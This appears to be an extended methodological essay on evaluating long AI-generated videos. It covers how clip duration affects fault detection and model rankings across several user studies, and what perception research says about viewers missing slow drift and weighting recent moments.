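Some faults, such as malformed hands, show up in short clips as well as long ones. A judge can spot a six-fingered hand in a single frame, without comparing it to earlier frames. If a model often gets hands wrong, a few dozen five-second clips of people should be enough to find out.

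Flicker lasts at most a few frames. When Zhao and colleagues tried to correct the colours and details of the newest chunk in memory, the picture flickered at the boundaries between chunks. A five-second video from such a model has seven chunks, so viewers have six boundaries at which to see this flicker, and a longer clip mostly repeats it.

A sudden jump is also easy to see if it happens during the clip. If a model tends to jump at any time, some of the jumps will appear in short clips. At second 33, LongLive's video returns to its opening just as abruptly, but a clip of the first five seconds cannot show this.

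Short clips also reveal motion that is weak from the start, as the fall in dynamic degree from 65 to 37 shows. They show drift too if it is fast enough to appear within the clip, such as the changes after Yu and colleagues blocked the heads that rely on the first frame.

### How the chance of seeing a fault depends on clip duration

A small calculation shows why onset time matters so much. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements of any model.

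Suppose first that faults strike at random, at a constant average rate of one every 30 seconds. The probability that a clip of $d$ seconds contains at least one is

$$P(d)=1-e^{-d/30}.$$

For a five-second clip this is about 15%, and for a 60-second clip about 86%.

Now suppose that errors have to accumulate for 20 seconds before anything shows, and that visible faults then strike at the same rate as before. The probability is zero for any clip of up to 20 seconds, and for a longer clip it is

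$$P(d)=1-e^{-(d-20)/30}.$$

| Clip duration, from the start of the video | Faults possible from the start | Faults possible only after 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 15% | 0% |
| 10 s | 28% | 0% |
| 30 s | 63% | 28% |
| 60 s | 86% | 74% |

Under the first assumption, short clips are adequate if there are enough of them, because only the total amount of footage matters. Twelve five-second clips add up to a minute of video, and the chance that at least one of them shows a fault is 86%, the same as for a single one-minute clip. Under the second assumption, five-second clips never show a fault, however many there are.

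Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the fault. A constant rate may be a reasonable approximation for malformed hands, which can appear whenever hands are in view, but it is a poor one for faults that appear late. Yuan and colleagues rarely saw drift at the beginning of a video, and the problem Cao and colleagues describe cannot start until the model starts dropping frames from memory. A constant rate fits sink-collapse even less well. If every LongLive video returned to its opening at second 33, the probability of seeing the fault would be zero in a 30-second clip and 100% in a 40-second one.

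The assumption also determines what can be concluded when judges find no faults. Suppose they watch 1,600 different five-second clips, or 8,000 seconds of video, and find none. If faults occur at a constant rate, the judges can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one every 44 minutes, which would be an excellent result. But they would also find no faults if every video broke down at second 20.

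## Whether longer clips change which model people prefer

Faults that appear late in a clip change a ranking only if they hurt some models more than others. Testing this requires people to judge the same models at two clip lengths. Very few studies have done this, and most of them also changed something besides length.

### The cartoon study at 18 and 63 seconds

The clearest reversal comes from Dalal and colleagues, who generated the one-minute cartoons. A language model wrote 100 plots for Tom and Jerry, and each method made one video per plot. Paid participants recruited through Prolific compared pairs of videos of the same plot, without knowing which method made each video, on one of the four qualities at a time. The demographic percentages in the paper fit a panel of 128 people.

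All the methods restrict ordinary attention to short segments, but they differ in how they carry information between segments. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet compress the video into a fixed-size matrix. TTT-MLP, the researchers' own method, compresses it into the weights of a small neural network that keeps training while it processes the video. The sliding-window method attends only to nearby frames and keeps no summary.

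The researchers started with six methods, including local attention, which has no link between segments, and TTT-Linear, a simpler version of TTT-MLP. To save money, they first compared all six on 18-second videos. They then dropped local attention and TTT-Linear and tested the other four again at 63 seconds.

| Method | Average Elo score at 18 s | Average Elo score at 63 s |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 1032 | 991 |
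| Mamba 2 | 1006 | 978 |
| TTT-MLP | 1004 | 1033 |
| Sliding window | 993 | 999 |

The two models ranked highest at 18 seconds rank lowest at 63 seconds. The rank correlation between the two durations is −0.6, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. The scores imply that judges preferred Gated DeltaNet to TTT-MLP about 54% of the time at 18 seconds, but preferred TTT-MLP about 56% of the time at 63 seconds.

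Gated DeltaNet was ahead of TTT-MLP on all four qualities at 18 seconds and behind on all four at 63. The smallest swing was on consistency over time, from 7 points ahead to 38 behind, while naturalness of motion went from 37 ahead to 55 behind. If the longer videos had hurt Gated DeltaNet mainly by showing faces and kitchens that changed, consistency should have swung the most. Judges may have let their general impression of a video influence every answer, or the movement in Gated DeltaNet's longer videos may really have been worse.

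### What else changed between the two rounds

It is tempting to conclude that longer clips reversed the judges' preferences. There are several reasons to be careful.

Elo scores depend on which methods are in the comparison. The average across all methods is about 1000 in both rounds, so removing the weakest ones lowers the scores of those that remain. The four remaining methods averaged 1009 at 18 seconds and 1000 at 63. Mamba 2's 28-point drop is therefore not meaningful by itself, and only the gaps between methods within a round are. Comparing those gaps across rounds is valid only if one score per method accurately predicts the result of every pairing. Gated DeltaNet might have earned some of its lead at 18 seconds by beating local attention especially often, and local attention was not in the second round. Direct win rates between the finalists would show whether this happened, but the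 paper reports only Elo scores.

The models probably changed between rounds too, since the 18-second videos likely came from the 18-second stage of training. The models were then trained for another 500 steps on 30-second videos and 250 on 63-second videos. TTT-MLP may have gained more from this extra training than the other models did.

The longer clips also had longer stories. An 18-second storyboard has six paragraphs, while a 63-second one has 21 and usually more changes of scene. A judge who preferred TTT-MLP at 63 seconds may have been responding to how it handles a complicated plot rather than to the clip's length. The ranking might have been different for minute-long clips of one simple scene.

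Chance could also explain these results. Dalal and colleagues give neither confidence intervals nor vote counts. Getting the 95% margin of error on a 54% preference down to four points would take about 600 direct comparisons. Detecting the swing of about ten points between the two lengths would take fewer, roughly 190 at each length, but it is unclear whether the study had that many for this pair. The correlation of −0.6 is weak evidence by itself, because ordering four models at random gives a value that low or lower about one time in five.

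The researchers treat the difference as real and attribute it to memory size. They reason that a matrix can hold enough of an 18-second video, which is about 100,000 tokens, but that the larger memory of TTT-MLP starts to help at 63 seconds, when there are more than three times as many. This explanation fits the fall of Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2, but not the rise of the sliding-window method from last to second, since that method has the shortest reach of the four finalists. It remained last on consistency, so its rise came from the other qualities.

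These models denoise the whole minute together, so drift through autoregressive extension does not explain the result. The study shows that a ranking at 18 seconds can fail to predict the ranking at 63 seconds, but it provides little evidence about models that extend their own output.

I find the reversal believable, mainly because the researchers had no reason to want the 18-second result. Their own method came third.

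### The risk of a shortlist

Comparing many methods on short clips and only the best on long ones is a sensible way to save money, provided the first round does not eliminate the method that would have won the second. The first round came close to doing so here, because keeping only the top two methods at 18 seconds would have eliminated both TTT-MLP and the sliding-window method, which finished first and second at 63 seconds.

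The researchers did not choose which models to test at 63 seconds strictly by score. At 18 seconds, TTT-Linear scored 1001.5 points and the sliding-window method scored 993, but the researchers dropped TTT-Linear because it did worse than TTT-MLP. The gap between TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP was 2.75 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of 50.4%, close to chance. It is unknown how TTT-Linear would have done at 63 seconds.

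Dropping local attention was much safer. The method scored 962.5, about 30 points below the next-lowest, and did worst on consistency. Since it cannot carry information from one segment to the next, there was little reason to expect it to recover in a longer video. A short first round can reasonably remove methods that are failing for a reason more time will not fix, but it is a poor way to choose among methods that are nearly tied.

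### The same models at 30 seconds and four minutes

*Echo-Infinity* reports a second comparison, in which preferences changed more with clip length. Thirty video-generation researchers watched videos from five methods and picked the best one for each of 50 prompts, once at 30 seconds and once at 240 seconds, giving 1,500 votes at each length.

| Method | Share of votes at 30 s | Share of votes at 240 s |
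|---|---|---|
| Echo-Infinity | 59.53% | 71.67% |
| Memorize-and-Generate | 14.73% | 2.13% |
| LongLive | 10.47% | 6.13% |
| MemFlow | 10.13% | 5.93% |
| ∞-RoPE | 5.13% | 14.13% |

The same method won at both lengths, but the second- and last-place methods swapped places when the clips were longer. Memorize-and-Generate, which compresses old frames at a fixed ratio, fell from 221 votes to 32. ∞-RoPE, which adjusts frame numbers to stay within the range used in training, rose from 77 to 212. The most preferred of the four older methods was therefore different at each length.

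The paper attributes the fall of Memorize-and-Generate to information lost through repeated compression, and the method's 240-second videos are severely degraded. It ranked second of five on automatic quality scores at 30 seconds and last at 240. The decline was not foreseeable from the shorter tests, because the method also scored best of the three older long-video methods in a separate five-second test that used only automatic scores.

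This study avoids one weakness of the cartoon study because it ran the older methods from their public checkpoints, without retraining them between lengths. But it used different prompts at each length, from VBench-Long at 30 seconds and from Meta's MovieGen collection at 240 seconds. ∞-RoPE had by far the lowest automatic score for following the prompt at 30 seconds, 74.67 against 80.28 or more for the others. If it handled the VBench-Long prompts badly, some of its later rise may be due to the change of prompts. The viewing rule also differed, since judges could skip much of a 240-second video.

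The result is also less certain than the number of votes suggests. Thirty people judged the same 50 groups of videos, so their votes were not independent. If everyone always agreed on a group, the 1,500 votes would be no more informative than 50, and chance could explain much of the change. Real judges disagree some of the time, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the paper reports no confidence intervals, so how much less likely is unclear.

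Picking only the best of five also gives little information about how the other four compare. ∞-RoPE could have taken second place by making a few excellent videos and many bad ones, so it would not necessarily have beaten LongLive in a pairwise test.

### A study in which the order held

*Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) found much less change. Its method learns long-range structure from real long videos, while a five-second model supervises the quality of every short stretch. Thirty-one people rated five methods on 25 sets of 30-second videos and 15 sets of 60-second videos, and could scrub through each video.

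| Method | Overall quality, 30 s | Overall quality, 60 s | Static artifacts, 30 s | Static artifacts, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues' method | 3.68 | 3.59 | 1.86 | 2.08 |
| Infinity-RoPE (∞-RoPE) | 3.23 | 3.11 | 4.12 | 3.03 |
| LongLive | 3.12 | 3.24 | 4.03 | 3.22 |
| Self-Forcing | 2.71 | 2.69 | 2.82 | 3.91 |
| CausVid | 1.98 | 2.06 | 2.98 | 4.08 |

On overall quality, only the second- and third-place methods swapped places, and they were about a tenth of a point apart. The global consistency ranking was almost as stable, with only the bottom two methods swapping places. Higher scores are better for overall quality, and lower scores are better for static artifacts.

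The ratings of static artifacts changed much more. Participants gave Infinity-RoPE and LongLive the worst ratings at 30 seconds, but gave Self-Forcing and CausVid the worst at 60. The dynamic degree changed in the same way, falling from 0.91 to 0.46 for Self-Forcing and rising from 0.64 to 0.82 for LongLive. It is hard to see why LongLive's videos would move more just because they were longer, so the choice of videos may have mattered here too.

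Self-Forcing's rating for static artifacts got worse by more than a point in the longer clips, while its overall rating hardly moved, from 2.71 to 2.69. People apparently noticed the stalled motion when asked about it, but it did not change how they judged the whole video. An overall ranking can therefore stay the same at two clip lengths even when a late fault is much more visible in the longer one.

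The two studies also disagree about LongLive and ∞-RoPE, which both tested. In *Echo-Infinity*, LongLive got more votes than ∞-RoPE at the shorter length and fewer at the longer one. Cai and colleagues found the opposite, though by tiny margins. The longer videos lasted four minutes in one study and one minute in the other, so the results could both be right. But we can't yet say that either method is generally better for long videos.

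Cai and colleagues tested two more methods only at 30 seconds, because testing them at 60 would have required retraining. One of them, a model trained on a mixture of video lengths, had the second-best rating for global consistency. A ranking at the longer length leaves out any method that was not retrained for it, which can make the order look more settled than it is.

### When only the size of the lead can change

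Other studies vary clip length but do not compare several competing models at each length. *Self Gradient Forcing* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a change to how Self-Forcing models are trained. Normal training teaches a model to read its memory of earlier frames, and the new method also uses errors in later frames to teach it to store those earlier frames better. The researchers paired each new model with an ordinary one that had the same starting point, prompts and random seeds, which makes this the best-controlled of the comparisons.

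Five-second videos were scored only automatically, and the two kinds of model were broadly comparable. People made more than 1,900 paired judgements of the 60-second and 240-second videos. The result for each pair is the percentage of judges who preferred the new model minus the percentage who preferred the old one.

| Type of model and starting point | Lead at 60 s | Lead at 240 s |
|---|---|---|
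| Frame by frame, causal ODE | 29.6 | 38.6 |
| Frame by frame, causal CD | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Frame by frame, teacher forcing | 45.1 | 48.7 |
| Chunk by chunk, causal CD | 32.9 | 34.3 |
| Chunk by chunk, teacher forcing | 37.5 | 44.9 |

The new model won every comparison, and its lead grew in four of the five pairs. But if the judgements were evenly spread, each cell had only about 190, so the margin of error on a change in the lead could be as much as 19 points. The largest change was 9. Viewers clearly preferred the new models at both lengths, but it is uncertain whether they preferred them more strongly at four minutes.

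The more important gap is that Zhuang and colleagues did not ask the same people about five-second clips. The automatic scores suggest that such a test might have ended in a tie. If so, short clips would have hidden a difference that viewers saw plainly at one minute.

In *MovieRoll*, Ge, Kong and colleagues (2026) had 59 professionals compare the paper's model with its rivals at 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The published win rates, from 67.0% to 90.3% for videos of a single event, combine all three lengths. Splitting the votes by length would come closest to testing whether a ranking from the ten-second clips on a public voting site still holds for one-minute clips.

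The models' automatic scores do change order as clips get longer. Helios-Distilled, a fast version of the Helios model, led LongLive 7.04 to 6.76 out of ten at 10 seconds but trailed it 4.13 to 6.09 at 60 seconds. CausVid rose from last to sixth among the eleven methods tested at both lengths because its low score hardly changed while several others fell below it. People might have voted the same way, but automatic scores don't show which model people prefer.

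In *Any Forcing* (2026), 48 judges compared the new model with two methods on short videos and two different methods on long ones. Because no rival was tested at both lengths, the study cannot show whether longer clips changed any rival's ranking.

### How much evidence there is

That leaves three studies in which people judged at least four of the same methods at two clip lengths, with results available for each length.

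| Study | Lengths | Methods in common | First place | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues | 18 and 63 s | 4 | changed | −0.6 |
| *Echo-Infinity* | 30 and 240 s | 5 | same | 0.1 |
| Cai and colleagues, overall quality | 30 and 60 s | 5 | same | 0.9 |

This evidence is thin because each correlation rests on only four or five methods, so one swap in the rankings can change it a lot. The short clips in all three comparisons were at least 18 seconds long. Many studies use five-second clips, and there is no direct comparison of human preferences between clips of that length and full-minute videos from the same models.

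Each study introduced a method designed for long videos, and that method won at the longer length. In the two studies where first place stayed the same, the new method was already well ahead at 30 seconds. A large lead may be more likely than a small one to hold at a longer length, but these studies cannot show whether a method that was not designed for long videos would keep a large lead from short clips.

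A cleaner experiment would use the same videos at both lengths, so that only the clip duration differed. Researchers could generate a minute of video from each model, show one group of judges the first five seconds and another group the whole minute, and compare the two rankings. This is especially easy with a model that finishes each segment of video before starting the next, because its first five seconds are the same whether or not it continues.

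## What viewers notice and remember in a long video

If both groups in this experiment ranked the models in the same order, the ranking might really be the same after a minute as after five seconds. But the people who watched the whole minute could also have missed the changing faces, or noticed them and forgotten them before voting. Psychologists and television engineers have studied both failures, though with photographs, morphing faces and broadcast pictures instead of generated video.

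### Slow changes

People often miss large changes in a scene, an effect psychologists call change blindness. In the classic demonstrations, something such as a blink, a film cut or a blank screen hides the moment of change. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested whether people also miss changes in plain view. They edited photographs so that one object appeared or disappeared, and dissolved each original into its edited version over 12 seconds. Eleven observers, who knew what kind of change to expect, watched each dissolve and then clicked on the place that had changed. They found 64% of the changes, while another group found 97% when the pictures switched instantly.

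In a second experiment, an object changed colour. Observers found 92% of the instant changes but only 31% of the gradual ones. Even the 31% overstates how many they saw, because people who only guessed which object would change were right 20% of the time. If observers guessed equally well when they missed a change, they saw only about 14% of the gradual changes ((0.31 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20)).

Simons and colleagues suggest one reason why colour changes were harder to find. A fading object is half transparent for a while, which looks wrong in a photograph, but a couch halfway between blue and green looks like an ordinary couch. A red jacket that slowly turns orange in a generated video is more like the couch. Larger changes weren't easier to find, but the largest covered only about 12% of the picture, so the result is weak evidence about a whole frame that turns purple.

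These observers were searching for a change, which people watching a video normally have no reason to do. In a study closer to normal viewing, *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) showed people online a cartoon living room in which a large couch slowly changed hue. The viewers knew they would have to answer a question about the couch, but not that its colour could change. Of 198 viewers, 78% said afterwards that they had noticed no change.

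Each person watched for a random time of up to 40 seconds, so some saw very little change, and whether people noticed was related to how long they had watched. The 78% figure is therefore not the miss rate for the full 40-second change.

### Why a changing face can seem to stay the same

Serial dependence may be part of the explanation, along with inattention. This effect can make an object look more like a similar one seen moments earlier than it really is. In an example from *Serial Dependence*, a green object looks teal to someone who has just seen a similar blue one.

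Manassi and Whitney (2022), in *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*, tested this with faces. Participants watched a 30-second video in which a young face gradually grew older. The final face then stayed on the screen for five seconds, and only at that point did they learn that they had to judge its age. They put it at 20.2 years on average. People who had seen only the final face put it at 25.5. Since a separate group had put the young face at 13, the video had pulled the judgement

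$$\frac{25.5-20.2}{25.5-13}\approx 42\%$$

of the way back to where it started. The effect also worked in reverse. When the face grew younger, people judged the final one to be 18.4 instead of 13. Each group had roughly 45 people, and each person gave a single answer, so nobody could learn what the test was about.

The 42% pull came from videos with heavy visual noise over the face. It was 28% without noise and about 48% when the noise increased during the video. The pull persisted after a 15-second gap between the video and the final face. It was stronger after 30 seconds of video than after six, and weaker when the face aged in a few visible steps.

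Frey and Whitney found the same bias towards what viewers had seen earlier when they tested the couch. Viewers who saw the longest changes chose a hue that the couch had shown about 13 seconds earlier in one experiment and 27 seconds earlier in another. In a further experiment, the couch suddenly became a boat of the same colour just as the question appeared. The average error towards the earlier colour was about 6 degrees of hue, compared with 18 when the couch remained a couch. The old colour apparently had less influence on how people judged a new object.

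Whitney co-authored both studies, so they don't independently confirm each other. Researchers disagree about whether serial dependence arises in perception, in the decision or in memory. The disagreement matters less to someone collecting ratings than to a psychologist, because the rating is wrong wherever the effect arises.

Earlier faces can affect judgements of different features in opposite ways. In *Different Coding Strategies for the Perception of Stable and Changeable Facial Attributes*, Burr, Taubert and Alais (2016) showed people a random sequence of faces and found that earlier faces pulled judgements of gender towards themselves but pushed judgements of expression away. Skill at recognising faces does not seem to prevent such bias. In *Super recognizers*, people with exceptional face recognition showed more serial dependence than ordinary observers when they adjusted one face to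 match another. A panel of experts might therefore also be biased by what they saw earlier.

### What people remember when they rate

Most judges rate a video after it ends, so a fault's effect on the rating depends on how well they remember it. *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) reports five experiments on faults in digital television. People rated a 30-second sequence lower when the worst picture came at the end rather than the beginning (a recency effect). The length of the bad stretch made little difference, and the best predictor of the rating was how bad the picture got at its worst.

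Aldridge measured the recency effect in 30-second sequences. The same fault typically lowered ratings by about half a point more on a five-point scale when it appeared in the last ten seconds than in the first ten. The two models in the five-second user study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues were only 0.3 points apart. The scales and material are different, but a half-point shift from timing alone could change which model wins a close comparison.

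Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995), in *Recency effect in the subjective assessment of digitally-coded television pictures*, point out that the standard method for assessing television pictures, which uses ten-second presentations, does not easily handle quality that varies over time.

Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, turned the effect into a model. Their subjects rated a three-minute video continuously and also gave overall ratings to segments of 10 to 180 seconds. In the model, a moment's weight in the overall rating falls exponentially with its distance from the end. If a moment is $s$ seconds before the end, its weight is proportional to

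$$e^{-s/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly earlier moments lose their influence. Take $\tau=20$ seconds, a value chosen only for illustration. In a one-minute clip, the last ten seconds then carry 41% of the weight, the middle ten 12% and the first ten 3%. With equal weights, each would carry 17%. The model also gives extra weight to strong impairments, so a very bad moment can still count if it comes early.

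People also neglect duration when they judge things other than television faults. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students plotless film clips, some pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and some distressing, such as an amputation. Each clip had a version about half a minute long and another about three times as long. The students moved a slider to show how they felt as they watched, then rated the whole clip.

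For pleasant clips, tripling the length raised the average rating only from 50 to 53 out of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. For distressing clips, ratings of discomfort rose from 55 to 65, but the students had also felt worse as those clips went on. Once the researchers accounted for the most intense moment and the last ten seconds, length had almost no relation to the overall rating, with partial correlations of 0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for distressing ones. The students noticed that some clips were longer, but this didn't affect their ratings much. In a second study, 96 students ranked the same clips, and the length of the distressing ones affected the rankings less among students who ranked them from memory.

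Fredrickson and Kahneman also describe an earlier experiment in which participants read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the longer series only adds five more minutes of discomfort.

The rule that people remember the peak and the end does not always hold. For the distressing clips, the end barely improved the prediction once the peak was known, partly because these clips usually got worse until they finished. Viewers also differ. *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* (2020) compared streamed videos with a poor first segment to videos with a poor last segment. The end had more influence on 60% of viewers. For the rest, either the beginning mattered more or neither dominated.

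### Tired and impatient raters

The viewers in these experiments watched a few minutes of material at most, or came to a laboratory. Paid online raters may have dozens of long videos to rate. Annotators for *NarrLV* (2025), a test of storytelling in long generated videos, needed three to six minutes to watch each video and answer the questions. According to the survey *Video Quality Assessment* (2024), researchers usually limit sessions to 30 to 45 minutes and schedule breaks between them to avoid fatigue. At the *NarrLV* pace, a rater would finish 5 to 15 videos per session. *PhyGround* (2026), a test of whether generated videos obey physics, also limited fatigue by assigning each annotator about 12.6 videos on average.

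Skipping is harder to prevent. A worker who earns a fixed amount per comparison saves a few seconds by skipping through two five-second clips, but nearly two minutes by skipping through two one-minute clips. *SENSEI* (2020), a study of streaming quality, did not pay anyone who played a video for less than its full length. Matsuda and colleagues flagged crowd workers who finished suspiciously fast for the length of the videos. They excluded 227 workers in total, but some showed other patterns of careless answers, so the figure does not show how many skipped.

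A playback log can show that a video played, but not that the rater watched it. It can also reveal playback delays. In early tests for *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (2022), playback took more than 15% longer than the video's length in 24.8% of submissions. This fell to about 5% once the software downloaded each video in advance. Buffering would be a particular problem in a test of generated video, because a viewer could mistake the pause for stalled motion.

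No published study seems to have measured whether raters skip more or tire sooner as generated clips get longer, though they probably do. But a rater who jumps from the first seconds to the last might notice a changed face more easily than one who watches everything. In the colour experiment by Simons and colleagues, observers found 41% of changes when a blank screen separated the two pictures, ten percentage points more than when they watched the change happen. One participant in a pilot study worked this out herself, so she memorised the colours at the start, closed her eyes and opened them again at the end.

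### What to expect with generated video

None of these findings on perception and memory come from generated video, so the predictions that follow are inferences.

Viewers will probably under-report slow identity drift. When a face changes gradually over 40 seconds, there is no single moment when the change stands out, and the face's earlier appearance may influence how viewers see it later. Viewers also don't know the character. *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* cites a large body of evidence that people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, even in high-quality images, and much better at matching faces they know. Drift might therefore be more obvious in a video of a famous actor than in one of an invented person.

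Generated video differs from the laboratory material in ways that could make drift easier or harder to see. Nothing else moved in the photographs that Simons and colleagues used. In a generated video, the woman turns her head and walks into the shade, so the viewer has other things to watch and can attribute a slightly different face to the movement or the light. If the picture also gets noisier, Manassi and Whitney's results suggest that the noise could further bias the viewer's perception towards her earlier appearance and help hide the change. However, drift can also produce something that should look odd, such as an astronaut's visor turning transparent.

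Viewers will probably rate a video much lower if it collapses at the end. If the frame turns purple and blurry in the last ten seconds, the worst moment is also the most recent one, so both findings about memory point to a low rating.

A bad middle should lower the rating less if the video ends well. *Towards Perceptually Optimized End-to-end Adaptive Video Streaming* (2018) found signs of this in streamed video. Viewers seemed to forgive or forget earlier problems if the picture had recovered before they gave their rating. This is the least certain of the three predictions, because Hands and Avons found that the worst moment matters a great deal, and some collapses are very bad.

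If it is right, though, a longer clip is not always a harsher test. LongLive's video, for example, jumps back to its opening at about second 33. A 35-second clip would end just after the jump, while a 48-second clip would continue with 15 seconds of normal video. Viewers might rate the longer clip higher even though both contain the same fault. Anyone comparing ratings at two clip durations therefore has to consider both how many faults each clip contains and when they occur.

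Self-Forcing's overall rating stayed steady in the study by Cai and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with the recency effect. If the motion faded late in the longer videos, the recency effect should have lowered that rating. Perhaps viewers mind a still picture less than an ugly one, or the choice of videos at each length explains the result.

### Whether anyone has tested this

No study seems to have tested these predictions directly on generated video. The closest is a user study in *AdaState* (2026), which tested whether quality falls as videos get longer. Forty paid raters each scored ten five-second and ten 30-second videos, and were told to watch every one in full. They answered one question about camera motion, action and scene development, and another about whether the video showed what the prompt described. Neither question was about whether a face or a colour had changed.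 The study also did not place the same fault at different points in a video, so it can't separate what raters saw from what they remembered.

*SNF-Bench* (2026) already provides material for a better test. To check automatic scores, it adds faults of known size to reference videos, including gradual background shifts, brightness and colour changes, late freezing and repeated motion. Showing people such videos, with the same fault early in some copies and late in others, would test the predictions about memory. Varying how gradually the fault develops would test the prediction about slow drift.

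### Reasons to expect better from judges

Raters who know what to look for should notice more drift than ordinary viewers. Simons and colleagues report that people could see the gradual changes when they attended to the right part of the picture. General instructions may not be enough, since their observers knew that something would change colour and still missed most of the changes. Telling raters to "watch her earrings" is probably much more useful than telling them to "look for changes", but someone has to know in advance which detail will drift.

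Knowing about a change does not remove serial dependence either. Frey and Whitney repeated their experiment in a laboratory, over 1,924 trials, with 12 people who knew that the couch would change. They still erred towards the earlier colour, by an average of 3 units compared with 14 in the online experiment. The two experiments used different colour scales, so these numbers are only roughly comparable. The recency effect may be easier to remove, since it disappeared in Hands and Avons' experiments when people rated the picture continuously.

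Side-by-side viewing also helps, because the judge no longer relies only on memory. If one beach has turned neon blue and the other hasn't, the judge can see the difference. Crowd workers can compare long videos well, and Matsuda and colleagues describe tasks in which most workers were right about 80% of the time or more. But the second video is a reference only for what the two have in common. If the prompt asks for a woman, two models will generate two different women, and neither video shows what the woman in the other looked like forty seconds ago. Tests such as the one in *Clean Forcing* (2026), whose raters compared only seconds 40 to 50 of each video, have the same limit.

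Drift that nobody notices may not be a problem. If a cushion slowly changes from blue to green in a video meant to play in the background of a café, the developer has little reason to fix it, especially if the fix is an anchor frame that makes everything move less. A judge who misses the change is still rating the video correctly for that use.

Drift matters more in other uses. A company may need its product to stay the same colour throughout an advertisement, even if no viewer would complain. A film editor may cut straight from second 55 of a generated shot to second 5, so the audience sees a character's face as it looked at each moment, one right after the other.

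## Studies that ask people to rate or compare whole long videos

The obvious way to find out how much viewers mind late faults is to show them the whole video. Papers that introduce a long-video model now commonly do this, using similar user studies. The researchers generate a video for each prompt with their own model and several rivals, hide the models' names and shuffle the order. Judges get the complete videos, then pick the best one or score each one. They answer a few separate questions, including one about consistency over time. The one-minute tests by Dalal and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues broadly follow this design.

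In *Reward Forcing*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep the benefits of an anchor frame without freezing the picture. Their model blends each frame that leaves its memory into the anchor, so the anchor slowly changes with the video. Twenty people scored the model's videos and those of CausVid, Self-Forcing and LongLive.

In *Streaming Autoregressive Video Generation via Diagonal Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) mainly aimed to generate video faster. Their model, DiagDistill, spends more denoising steps on the first pieces of a video and fewer on the later ones. They recruited 93 people to compare it with five other models, partly to check that the quality of the later pieces had not dropped.

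*OmniMem* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that stores a video's whole history and retrieves the parts most relevant to each new piece. Fifteen people compared its videos with those from LongLive and from MemFlow, which keeps a fixed-size bank of memories.

| | Lu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zhao, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video length | about a minute in the paper's other long comparisons; not stated for the study | up to 45 s | 60 s |
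| Judges | 20, background not given | 93, mostly from computing | 15, background not given |
| Prompts | 20 | 50 | 50 sequences of six prompts |
| Task | score four videos from 1 to 4 | choose between two videos | pick the best of three, once per question |
| What "consistency" covers | quality, coherence, drift and artifacts over the whole video | whether quality holds up | subject identity, scene layout and visual style |
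| Judgements reported | 1,600, each with three scores | 150 per pair of models, or 150 per person and pair | 750 per question |

### What the judges were asked

All these studies include a question about consistency, but a judge who took the wording literally would look for different faults in each.

If a woman's face changes halfway through a video while the picture stays sharp, the question in the OmniMem study covers the change directly, because it includes the subject's identity and mentions subjects who reappear after a long absence. Liu and colleagues describe long-term consistency as "quality maintenance", which fits blur and bad colour better than a new face, so a judge could reasonably decide that the quality had not dropped. Lu and colleagues asked about both kinds of problem at once, so a low score from their judges could mean a changed face, a blurry picture or some other artifact.

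A video in which nothing moves could score well on any of these questions. Lu and colleagues guarded against this by asking a separate question about movement, with instructions to mark down static or repetitive patterns. These instructions cover stalled motion and some kinds of looping. The OmniMem study instead included movement in its question on overall quality.

Judges also need to know what the prompt specified. *TokensGen* (Ouyang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) generated videos of up to two minutes, including one from a prompt about a rider on a forest path. The prompt specifies soft daylight at the start and a low, golden sun later, while the forest opens up to reveal mountains and a river. A judge who had not read it might mistake the golden light for a colour shift. The rider's coat, however, should stay the same throughout. If judges are asked only whether the video is consistent,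 they have to work out for themselves which changes are allowed.

### Why the questions have to be separate

The results from Zhao, Wu and colleagues show that which model wins can depend heavily on the question judges are asked. Each video had to follow six prompts in turn, one every ten seconds. Judges compared the three models' videos for the same prompts and picked a winner for each question.

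| Model | Text alignment | Overall quality | Long-range consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMem | 60.8% | 65.7% | 56.1% |
| MemFlow | 24.3% | 21.9% | 18.0% |
| LongLive | 14.9% | 12.4% | 25.9% |

OmniMem won on every question, but the ranking of the other two models depended on the question. Judges picked MemFlow over LongLive by 164 votes to 93 on overall quality, and LongLive over MemFlow by 194 to 135 on consistency. For a filmmaker who can't use OmniMem and needs a heroine who looks the same for a full minute, LongLive was apparently the better choice, but a study with one overall question would have ranked MemFlow higher.

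The wording explains part of the reversal. For overall quality, judges considered whether objects were complete, whether the motion was meaningful and dynamic, and whether there was flicker or another artifact. These criteria left out whether the subject stays the same, so the "overall quality" question did not cover the whole experience of watching the video.

LongLive's anchor frame also fits the pattern, because it keeps appearance steady but can limit movement. Zhao, Wu and colleagues show examples in which LongLive's videos repeat their early content, though MemFlow's videos also repeat themselves.

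LongLive may have placed second because it ignored some of its prompts, which can make a video more consistent. For example, if the fourth prompt sends the heroine out into the rain but the video keeps her in the kitchen, the setting stays the same. LongLive got the fewest votes for following the text, which fits this explanation. However, an automatic comparison of each ten-second stretch with its prompt gave LongLive and MemFlow almost equal scores, so the explanation is far from certain.

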